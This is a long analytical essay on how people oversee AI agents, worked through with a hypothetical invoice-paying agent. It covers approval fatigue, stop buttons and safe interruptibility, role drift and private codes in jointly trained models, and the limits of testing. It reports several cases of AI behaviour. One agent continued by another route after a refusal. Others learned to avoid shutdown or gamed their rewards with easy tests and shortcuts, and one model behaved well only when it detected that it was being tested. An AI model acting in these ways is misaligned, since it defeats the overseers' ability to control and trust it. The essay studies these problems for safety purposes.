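The best recent figures come from coding agents that ask programmers for permission to run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

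This decline is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Many users stop reading altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

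Anthropic was arguing for its alternative, a classifier that reviews each action automatically. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did not get worse in long sessions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and their own projects were not at risk, so they might have been either more or less careful at work.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, adding a person to catch what the classifier misses would help very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, about 5%. The classifier isn't a gate in Anderson's sense either, because nobody can test it completely. An invoice firm could reasonably let a classifier raise alarms and keep the rule about approvals in ordinary code.

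Users can also have high approval rates for different reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, so a tool shouldn't treat it as growing trust. Experienced Claude Code users approve automatically more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They seem to have moved their attention from single requests to the course of the work.

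An agent can keep pursuing an action after a person refuses it. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had tried to set. An invoice agent whose bank transfer is refused might likewise try a card payment. The gate needs to block whatever the refusal was meant to prevent, for instance by stopping all payments on that invoice until a clerk reopens it.

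### What the reviewer gets to see

In the assembled agent, the clerk sees a list of payments, each traceable to a one-sentence report on one message. In the trained agent, the clerk may see only a request to pay $6,200 and the model's own explanation, which makes errors harder to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably find agents' mistakes by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work as it happens.

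A request can also be accurate but uninformative. In 31 of the 290 file incidents, the request showed the user a command but not its effects. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that file contains, even though the command looks routine.

People seem to engage more with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. They may reject most of those plans because they want something done differently, not because they have found a danger. Approving a plan also saves effort, since one decision replaces many. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that every method of reducing fatigue in current products either widens what the agent may do unchecked or depends on a correctly configured sandbox.

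Seeing an agent's steps may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and participants working with the agent got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In the second, participants used different summaries to look for errors in finished work. They found the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements.

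People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had been reasonable. The third study tested a new display that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The samples are small, but the results are a reason not to assume that a readable plan made the clerk good at checking the assembled agent.

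In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how people handle work that looks finished by giving 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The code passed the checks provided, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

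Asking a clerk how sure they are would therefore tell the firm little. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Seeing a visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

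None of these studies involved clerks approving payments, but they suggest some changes to the firm's gate. It should rarely ask for approval, and should ask about things a clerk can verify. A $5,000 limit does neither very well, since it stops many routine invoices and misses small frauds like the forged letter. The scaffold could instead hold the first payment to any account new to the register. Its request should show when a clerk added the account and who confirmed it by phone, based on the firm's own records. The agent's explanation can appear underneath. The firm can also occasionally plant forged requests and count how many its clerks refuse.

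### Stopping the agent

Approval holds one action until somebody agrees to it, whereas a stop applies to everything the agent might do next and takes effect only if somebody notices a problem. The firm should state the stop as a separate claim: "After an authorised person presses stop, the system starts no new payment." This is a safety property, much like Ray's example of an assistant that must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A gate that holds the bank login can enforce it by refusing every later request, whatever the model does.

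A stop must cover the whole system, including any helpers the agent has started and any payments it has scheduled. It should also leave the records in order, because an agent halted between sending a payment and logging it could pay the same invoice twice when it restarts. A stop can't recover money already sent, so it can't replace the check on new accounts.

The gate can't keep the agent from influencing whether anyone presses the stop button. If being stopped lowers the agent's score in training, it may learn to avoid whatever leads to a stop, including worrying a clerk.

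### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied how shutting down a robot can change what it learns. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching boxes matters more and earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and bring it in. The robot may learn from this to stay inside, even though its owners wanted it to go out.

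Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as an override that temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action. A learner is safely interruptible if, in the long run, the overrides don't change what it learns to do when left alone. Whether this holds depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. A similar method called Sarsa moves it towards

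r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that actually came next, including one forced by an override.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 7 for sorting inside and 10 for fetching a box from outside, but an override in the rain makes it return with nothing, for a reward of 0. Stepping outside earns no reward, and the discount factor γ is 1. Q-learning gives stepping outside a value of 10, because its update uses the value of the best next action even when somebody prevented that action. Sarsa averages 10 and 0 to get 5, so the robot learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

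The proof for Q-learning depends on demanding conditions. The agent must face a limited set of situations that it can tell apart, and it must keep trying every action in each of them forever. The overrides must also sometimes fail to take effect, at a rate that shrinks slowly enough for the agent to keep learning what happens without them.

Language-model agents learn differently, but the simple policy gradient can have the same bias as Sarsa. If the developer gives stopped runs a reward of zero, an approach worth 10 that clerks stop half the time counts as 5. Discarding the stopped runs doesn't help, because a run with zero reward produces no update. The developer could correct this by dividing the reward of each completed run by its chance of not being stopped, which here restores the value to 10. But this requires knowing that chance and fails for approaches that clerks always stop.

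Even with a perfect correction, the theorem covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, and the invoice agent's weights don't change while it works. A model that has read about off switches can work out, without ever being stopped, that a stop would prevent it from finishing the month's payments. The theorem also assumes that the override works, so it provides no evidence that an agent able to disable the button would leave it alone. Thornley's POST, the condition on preferences about the length of a run, more directly addresses the motive to avoid being stopped, but so far the evidence for it comes from simple games.

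### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The article applies equally to assembled and trained systems because it doesn't mention planners, models or any other part.

Under the article, the system must enable its overseers to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. A separate article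 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists and works, but it is harder to confirm that people can oversee a system "effectively", as Article 14 requires. If reviewers refuse one dangerous request in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, a provider could still say that it had enabled them to refuse the other six. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so the invoice firm would learn more from the test with planted requests than from a statement of compliance.

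The firm probably has no duty under Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and border control, but not paying a company's bills. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

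## Claims that lose their content when parts are trained together

Article 14 applies to any system because it mentions no internal parts. The designer's sixth claim, that the planner only plans and that its goal is the text the firm gave it, is entirely about one part. The trained invoice agent has no planner, so the first half of the claim is neither true nor false of it. A developer could instead keep the planner, reader and payer as three models and train them together on the monthly score. The diagram would look the same, but the claim might no longer hold, depending on what training had done to the planner.

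### How joint training changes a message

In the assembled agent, the reader learned its job from invoices with correct answers attached. In joint training, the reader writes a message m, the planner acts on it, and at the end of the month the whole team gets a score R. The policy gradient shifts the reader's weights in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(m)

This expression has no term for whether m accurately reports what is on the invoice. If leaving out a change of account makes payments go out sooner, and this raises the score, training teaches the reader to leave it out.

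Because the planner and the reader are trained together, they can develop a private code. For example, the reader might happen to write "kindly" more often about doubtful invoices, and the planner might learn to hold those invoices back. An accountant reading the log would not know that the word signals doubt.

Some systems pass numbers between their parts instead of words. Backpropagation can then run through the message itself, using the chain rule from calculus:

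∂R/∂θ = ∂R/∂m × ∂m/∂θ

Here θ denotes the weights of the part that produces the message m, and ∂R/∂m is the rate at which the final score R changes as m changes.

Parts that are trained together can still keep their intended roles. If an accurate report is the most useful thing the reader can send, training will favour accurate reports. The reader may stop reporting accurately if some other message scores higher in training, and a developer may not know beforehand whether such a message exists.

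### Translation, pictures and concepts

Researchers saw this effect before anyone built agents from large language models. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked two translation programs, one from French to English and one from English to German. After each program had learned its own task from human translations, the researchers trained the pair together, rewarding only the German output. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation out of 100, the German rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38, so the second program had learned to translate from text that was no longer good English.

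Rewarding fluent English brought the English score back up to 21.63. But a fluent message can still be about something else, so Lee and colleagues added a reward for messages that matched a photograph of the scene. This raised the English score to 23.65 and the score for the final German output to 27.87.

Neural module networks divide the work more explicitly. To check whether "all the dogs are black" is true of a pair of photographs, a network runs a small program: find the dogs, filter out the ones that aren't black, count both groups and compare the counts. Each step is a module with its own learned weights. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) tested whether modules trained on final answers did the jobs they were named after. Experts marked the correct output of every module for 536 examples, and the researchers scored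 how well the modules' outputs matched on a scale from 0 to 1. The best possible score was 0.89 because of the limited image regions available to the modules.

| Design | Correct final answers | Match with the intended steps |
|---|---|---|
| One network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with a counter that also corrects for overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
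| The same, with restricted inputs and direct training for some modules | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counter had access to the picture, so it could find and filter objects itself. In one example, the count was right even though the "find" module's output was meaningless. A counter that could only add depended on the earlier modules' outputs, so training for correct counts also tended to improve those modules. Restricting inputs helped for a similar reason. If the module that finds cars receives information that the sentence says "red car", it may find only the red ones, which makes the filter redundant.

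More faithful modules did not make the picture system better at unfamiliar combinations of steps. In a version for questions about text, however, training the modules directly raised the score on a new kind of question from 32.3 to 78.3. Keeping modules in their roles therefore sometimes improves performance, but a developer can't rely on it to do so.

Concept bottleneck models show how an accurate label can still mislead. Such a model estimates concepts that people understand, such as whether a patient's tremors have increased, and then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a test with three independent yes-or-no facts. The correct answer was yes if at least two of them were true, but the model had concepts for only two of the facts. Those two settle the answer if they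 agree; otherwise it depends on the third.

The score was the chance of ranking a random yes case above a random no case. Anyone who knew only the two facts could score at most 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so the two numbers must also have carried information about the third fact.

Training the parts separately did not fully prevent this. In another test, a network learned to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5, and was then given pictures that contained neither. A second network, using only those estimates, could tell odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, while the true labels would have allowed only 50%. The first network had never been trained to tell odd from even, but its estimates were probabilities, and small differences between them depended on the digit's shape. Similarly, when a separately trained reader reports "93% sure this is genuine",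 the number may convey more about an invoice than how likely it is to be genuine.

### Language models trained as a team

The same thing happens with language models. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) uses the term "role drift" for when a module stops doing its assigned job while the system's final score holds up or improves. In one of the paper's systems, a Decomposer reads a question with some background passages and splits it into simpler questions, which a much smaller Solver answers. Training on final answers raised accuracy from about 0.24 to 0.55. But the share of sub-questions that already contained the answer also rose, from 14% to 60%, because the Decomposer was solving the problem itself and leaving the Solver to copy the answer.

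Most of this change came suddenly. After the fourth of ten passes through the training data, the share tripled in a single pass. An auditor who approved the Decomposer just before then would soon have been wrong about it.

In the other system, a reader answers yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. The researchers swapped the passage for one that implied the opposite answer and checked whether the reader changed its answer. It did so 86% of the time before training and 54% after. Ignoring the passage would have scored about 51%. The reader had come to rely on what it had learned in earlier training. An invoice reader with this fault might keep reporting Harrow Paper's old account after a genuine change.

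To keep modules in their roles, Cao and colleagues add a penalty called Role Anchor. For each possible next token v, they compute

u(v) = log p(v | role instructions) − log p(v | neutral instructions)

which measures how much the role instructions raise or lower the probability of that token. The penalty grows as these differences, after subtracting their average, move away from their values before joint training. The module can still improve at its task, but its instructions have to keep steering it in the same way. This assumes that the instructions had the right effect to begin with, which the researchers checked before training.

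With the penalty, the reader followed the evidence 87% of the time, compared with 59% without it at the same stage, and accuracy was 0.38 instead of 0.45. The Decomposer stopped giving away answers but lost an average of 86% of its accuracy gain. That figure probably depends on the penalty's strength, because accuracy partly recovered at the strongest setting. The models were also small, and there were only three runs of each kind. Still, anyone looking only at final accuracy would have greatly overestimated how well the Decomposer had learned to decompose.

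A module can also stop contributing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a team in which one agent plans a mathematical solution and another carries out the steps. They measured a message's influence by blocking the model's access to it and recording how much the next output changed. Both agents had influence before joint training, but afterwards the second had much less and often sent blank messages or copied the plan. The team's score on a standard test fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

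They traced part of the cause to the training formula, which divided the credit for each run by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a six-turn run both succeed, each turn in the shorter run gets three times the weight. Runs with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so training favoured them. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The formula rewarded idleness unintentionally, and no one could have learned this from a description of the agents' roles.

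However, *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training a team can reinforce specialised roles. Its method gives each agent a reward for its own job in addition to the team's reward. In a programming team, the tester's own reward depends on how many of its tests a known correct program passes. But a correct program also passes easy tests, so this reward would not stop a tester from writing only easy ones, the same hack that appeared in the MONA experiments. The coder and tester can become more different from each other without either doing quite what its name suggests.

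Separate weights don't guarantee separate roles either. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes a system that translates planning puzzles into a formal language for a solver program. The system can take a shortcut by weakening the puzzle's goal so that the solver succeeds. The paper reports that training three separate models as actor, judge and editor failed, while using one shared model for all three roles greatly reduced the shortcuts. The proposed explanation is that separate weights gave the actor more ways to raise the solver's score without the other two roles holding it back.

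Messages between agents may not stay in English. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) describes a team whose critic receives the planner's plan as the model's internal numbers, although the critic's instructions are in plain English. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes from several such lines of research that agents' messages don't automatically stay readable when training rewards the agents' joint performance.

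### Three ways to lose a claim

These results make it possible to say more exactly what can happen to a claim such as "the planner only plans".

A claim about one part of a system may lose its content because the part no longer exists. Developers now train single models to reproduce the work of whole teams of agents, a process called distillation. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes teams with a planner, a tool caller and a verifier that generate training examples for one end-to-end model. *AgentArk* (2026) aims to have a single model reproduce a team's debate "within a single forward pass". After distillation, the claim "the verifier checks every plan" describes the team that produced the examples, but the product has no verifier.

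A part may remain in the system but no longer do what its name says. The Decomposer still received the question first and wrote sub-questions, so a diagram of the system was correct except for that part's name. This is more dangerous than a missing part, because an auditor can inspect the mislabeled part and may be reassured by it.

The claim may also become an open question about the trained model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a box-pushing agent that has no planning module. Researchers found patterns inside the network that represented its intended routes, and altered them to force particular plans. When they made these changes in the last layer, the agent followed the altered plan 98.8% of the time for its own route and 80.6% for a box's route. Changes based on random patterns worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively. The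 agent therefore did plan, but researchers had to discover this by experiment because its design neither required planning nor ruled out the same network doing other things as well.

Four well-known safety proposals each made claims of this kind, and they have lost different amounts of content.

### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

The argument for factored cognition, Ought's way of splitting up long tasks, is that if people can check each step and the steps combine correctly, they can trust the whole even if no one understands all of it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes an early test using arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument but not the review, and this was enough to expose some of the invalid arguments.

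Iterated amplification turns such a procedure into training data. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a person H and a model X that knows nothing:

1. H receives a question, such as whether to pay an invoice, and splits it into smaller ones, such as which order it matches and whether the account is in the register.
2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions, and H combines their answers.
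3. X trains to give H's combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
4. The improved X helps H with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

If each question splits into five and the process goes six levels deep, one answer can depend on 5⁶ = 15,625 smaller ones. Experiments tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a program in the role of H. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The experiments didn't test whether people can split up messy real tasks.

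The finished model X no longer follows the steps. Christiano and colleagues write that the "hierarchical decomposition itself is discarded as an artifact of training," and that the model may solve the task in a completely different way. They consider this an advantage, since solving pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole. But the claim "people can check every step" then applies only to the procedure used to train the model.

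A developer could restate the claim as "Every answer the model learned to give came from steps that people could check, and no reward depended on later results." Like the claim for myopic training, this describes the training signal, and an auditor could check it in the developer's records. It would be false of the invoice agent, which is scored monthly. Where it is true, it removes the incentive to exploit the clerk's later decisions. But the model also has no reason to look up the register if nobody in the training procedure ever did.

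The firm could also compare the finished model with its teacher. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person, helped by the model, inspects the model whenever it changes. A clerk with a copy of the agent could work slowly through 200 invoice cases and check whether the fast agent reaches the same decisions. Agreement would be useful evidence about ordinary mail but weaker evidence about a fraudster's letter, because the fraudster can keep changing the letter until he finds a version that the model's shortcut handles badly.

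### Language agents with written goals

The second half of the sixth claim, that the planner's goal is the firm's text, comes from a 2023 argument by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini about language agents. These agents store their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. The surrounding program repeatedly calls a language model to update the file and choose the next action. People can learn the agent's goals by reading the file and change them by editing a sentence.

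They argued that this avoids the main difficulties of giving an AI a goal. A robot rewarded for the height of a toy brick may turn the brick over instead of stacking it. With a language agent, someone can ask for the red brick to be put on the blue one, and the language model can interpret the instruction. They also thought it would be hard for the model to pursue a secret goal, because nobody tells it that its answers control an agent, its weights don't change while it works, and any long-term scheme would have to be in the file, where people could read it.

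They concluded from this that the risk could be much lower. They started from another philosopher's estimate of about a 10% chance that people would permanently lose control of advanced AI if someone builds it, and their two illustrative calculations reduced that to 0.05% and 1.9%. These are reductions by factors of 200 and about five, so the size of the benefit was very uncertain even on their own assumptions.

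Training on results weakens each of the supporting reasons. The developer of the trained invoice agent wrote a numerical score, so the problem of rewarding the wrong thing returns, whatever the instruction says. The model practised with payment tools for thousands of simulated months, so it has almost certainly learned that its outputs cause actions. Its weights stay fixed between releases, but they already contain whatever habits earned a high score. The file can still contain the instruction "pay this week's invoices that match an order" while the agent leaves its warnings until the last line of a note, a habit that nobody wrote down as a goal.

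A written goal can also lose its influence during a task without further training. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this goal drift, and gives the example of a verifier that focuses so much on accepting only answers beyond doubt that it delays the team's task. A file stating the team's goal would still be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to what the verifier did next.

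The best restatement describes the function the system computes: "If the firm changes its instruction and nothing else, the agent's payments change as the new instruction requires." The firm can test this by telling the agent to pay only invoices under $1,000, or to pay nobody this week. Capable models would probably pass most such tests, which would support much of the original hope. But the tests can't establish that the instruction is the agent's only goal, because an agent that follows every instruction and also prefers quick approvals would pass them too. That claim is now an open question about the trained model, and nobody can settle it by reading the file.

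### Cognitive Emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, would limit the kind of thinking a system does. A chess program built this way would play well "for the same reasons" that people do. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how, and wanted to minimize it and record where it was. Simple, understandable pieces would make up the rest. The resulting system would have roughly human abilities and fail in roughly human ways, so existing laws and institutions could deal with it.

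The company shared few technical details, which makes the claim hard to judge even for a system built as intended. It did offer one useful test, which is that people should be able to replace a human in any organisation with such a system without drastically changing how the organisation behaves. The invoice firm could turn this into a system property: "On the same invoices, the agent makes no more mistakes of any listed kind than our clerks do." An auditor could check this by giving the agent and the clerks the same thousand cases.

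But the restatement leaves out "for the same reasons", and the safety argument depends on that phrase. Two systems that agree on a thousand invoices may disagree on the next one if they reached their answers differently. Joint training can also easily produce what Conjecture called a leak, meaning unexplained behaviour behind an apparently clear description. The concept bottleneck whose two numbers also encoded a third fact is a small example.

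The promise of human-level ability is meaningful, but it is false of the leading general models, and an agent can exceed the human range just by running as a thousand copies. Even a perfect emulation would not solve the firm's original problem, because forged letters fool human clerks too. Conjecture acknowledged that its path would be slower than building end-to-end systems and that careless or malicious users could still cause disasters.

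### Weak calls in a strong system

Another argument is that a system can be safe because each model call in it is weak. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post from late 2024, argues that a model trained only to imitate human text has little pressure to exceed human ability and no reason to plan ahead or lie strategically. Developers can build more capable systems by combining many calls. Each call is still only meant to produce a plausible next piece of text, and people can read what passes between the calls.

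According to the post, the argument stops working once reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving hard problems, because training then favours planning ahead and the intermediate text only has to help with the final answer. The argument still applies, according to the post, after training on human feedback that makes a model more helpful without making it much more capable. Most leading models of 2026 have been trained well beyond that, so the argument no longer describes them, though it may still be right about the systems it was written for.

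Even in those systems, weak parts can combine into a strong whole. Engineers build computers from logic gates that each combine only a couple of bits, and iterated amplification works only if a person with several copies of a model can do more than one copy can alone. This is compatible with the weak-parts argument, which relies on the calls having no aims and the messages being readable. But the argument still needs a reason to think that combining the calls can't produce a plan nobody intended, or that somebody would notice such a plan in a long log.

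Readers of the post disputed how much worse reinforcement learning is. One argued that, at any given level of ability, a weak text generator trained to reason out loud is safer than a stronger one that does all its reasoning internally. The author replied that the level of ability shouldn't be taken as given, since the priority is to avoid reaching dangerous levels. Both points can be true, because the first is about which design to choose and the second is about whether to build something that capable.

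A developer could restate the claim in two ways. The first, "No training signal rewarded any call for the result of a run", is false of the invoice agent. The second, "No single call can solve a problem that takes a skilled person more than five minutes", is measurable and could be true of a particular model. By the AI Security Institute's estimate, GPT-6 Astra would exceed that limit on competition mathematics. As with limits on depth, a model within the limit could still accept a forged letter, because even a very weak call can do that.

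### Claims about one architecture

Defenders of these proposals can fairly reply that they described particular designs and argued that those designs are safer, and that other designs without the same properties don't refute that argument. If a firm builds an agent with a frozen language model, a readable goal file and no training on results, much of what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini said about language agents applies to it.

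The reply holds only for the conditional claim that such an agent would be safer. Predictions about AI in general also depend on what people build. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to be more capable and easier to use than their rivals, and thought customers would prefer systems they could understand. They also foresaw that developers would turn to reinforcement learning if language agents performed worse, and suggested confining it to modules for narrow tasks. Developers instead used it on the language model itself, which changed the part the argument relied on but kept the outward form of a language agent.

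A commenter under Ought's post raised a more basic objection, that assembled systems were never as easy to understand as their defenders assumed. The commenter would rather predict a system's behavior from what it was optimized for than from thousands of lines of code. They added that inputs that break a machine-learning system are probably easier to generate automatically, and so to guard against, and that scarce human attention might be better spent on specifying the outcome.

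The experiments on role drift partly support this. Someone who knew that the Decomposer was much stronger than the Solver, and that only the final answer earned a reward, could have guessed that the Decomposer would start giving answers away. Someone who knew only the modules' names would have expected the opposite. But knowing the objective isn't always enough to predict what the modules will do. In the mathematics team, one agent became idle partly because of a division by the number of turns, which few people would notice in a summary of what training rewarded.

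The objection is also stronger against large assemblies than small ones. An engineer can analyse a register check completely, but not a program with hundreds of thousands of instructions or a network of fifty interacting modules. The case for separate parts therefore depends on keeping the important ones small, which is easier for a payment rule than for a part that has to interpret a letter.

### What keeping the architecture would preserve

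If a developer keeps the planner, reader and payer separate, claims about their permissions still hold after joint training, because the scaffold controls which tools each model can use. No change to the reader's weights can give it a payment tool, so "the reader cannot call the bank" remains true. "The reader only reports what the invoice says" may no longer hold, because claims about a model's skills or intentions depend on its weights.

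To preserve the second kind of claim, the developer has to restrict training, for example by freezing a part. When Lee and colleagues froze the first translation program and trained only the second, the English score necessarily stayed at 27.18. The German score still rose to 22.37, a gain about three quarters as large as the one from joint training. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) also freezes a planner while another model learns to follow its plans, but then trains the planner in a second stage. After that stage, an auditor would have to check the planner's role again.

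Another way is to check messages before other agents see them. *ATC* (2026) writes each agent's role as a contract listing the functions it may perform, and enforces it before a message enters the shared conversation. If a message oversteps the role, the software corrects it and evaluates it again, so other agents don't act on the original. A contract for the invoice reader could allow it to report an account number but forbid it to recommend payment. This would catch an open breach of the role, but not a private code hidden in an ordinary report.

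Using separate parts doesn't mean that each part was trained only to imitate text. A firm that buys three capable language models in late 2026 will probably get ones that have already trained on the results of other tasks, so it can't say that each call is the work of a simple text predictor. It can still truthfully say that nobody trained the models together on its invoices, which rules out a code between them developed for that purpose.

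The firm can also restrict what messages can contain, which limits how much their meaning can change. Suppose each message from the reader must consist of one of 300 open order numbers and either "match" or "query". There are then 600 possible messages, so each can carry at most log₂ 600, or about 9.2, bits. Joint training could still teach the reader to send "match" when it shouldn't, but the reader could no longer pass on a fraudster's account number in a single message. But many short messages together can carry much more information than one. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no labels together revealed more about a picture than they had expected. The firm would therefore also need to limit how many messages the reader sends about each invoice.

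## Showing that a trained system has the stated property

Software can restrict the reader to its 600 permitted messages, but the firm has to test whether "match" still means that an invoice matches. An engineer can work out from a network's design, without running it, the limit on how deeply it can compute between readable points.

A firm can believe a claim because surrounding software enforces it, because someone calculated it from the design or training procedure, or because the trained model passed tests.

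### What each ground takes for granted

A property enforced by software holds for any model behind the scaffold. It fails if a payment can bypass the check, if the code has a bug, or if the supplier register is wrong. Software also can't settle matters of judgement, such as whether a note to a clerk gives fair warning.

Depth bounds, MONA's theorem and the information-flow theorems rest on calculation, which covers inputs that nobody has tried. But calculation applies only to the system as the developer described it. If the description leaves out a shared cache, or a reviewer who secretly waits for results, the conclusion may be false even though the mathematics is correct. Even a true conclusion may not rule out the harm.

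Tests are run on the trained model itself, so they can be used to assess the quality of a note. The results are reliable only if the test tasks resemble real ones, the grader notices failures, and the model behaves in a test as it would in real use.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose the developer runs the invoice agent on 3,000 test tasks, and it never pays a wrong account. If the runs are independent and the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean result is

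(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.1%, the chance is about 5%, and it is smaller for higher failure rates. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The agent's failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test can't show that. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million tasks would include about 1,000 failures. To reduce the bound to one failure in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs. A single failure among the 3,000 runs would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

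The 95% means that an agent that fails 0.1% of the time would produce a clean result in about one test out of 20. It is not the probability that the agent's failure rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on what the firm had reason to believe before the test. A developer with twenty versions that all fail 0.1% of the time should expect one of them to pass. If the developer sells that version because of its perfect record, the usual bound no longer applies.

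The test results can also easily fail to be independent. The developer might write 30 scenarios and make 100 copies of each with different names and amounts. If the agent treats all copies of a scenario alike, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 9.5%.

### Different mail and recognisable tests

The bound also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose 1% of the test messages are forged letters, and the agent falls for 5% of those but makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is 0.05%, so it has about a 22% chance of handling 3,000 messages without a mistake. If forged letters later make up 20% of messages, the failure rate rises to 1%, ten times the bound, although the agent hasn't changed. Fraudsters cause such shifts deliberately, because they send more of whatever works. The developer would learn more by testing 3,000 forged letters separately,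 though the resulting bound would cover only letters like those tested.

A model can also detect that it is being tested. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on models' internal workings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's misalignment evaluations, but it had detected when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic researchers then steered the model to suppress this awareness, to help with a pre-release audit.

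If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise provide evidence. A model that recognises 90% of 3,000 tests leaves 300 useful runs, which raises the bound from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. The developer usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, and so can't simply correct the bound.

### The same questions in different scaffolds

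The software around a model can also change. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured the effect by giving six leading models safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scoring 60,112 answers in all. The questions tested whether the models showed social bias, accepted common falsehoods, agreed with a user's opinions, and refused harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

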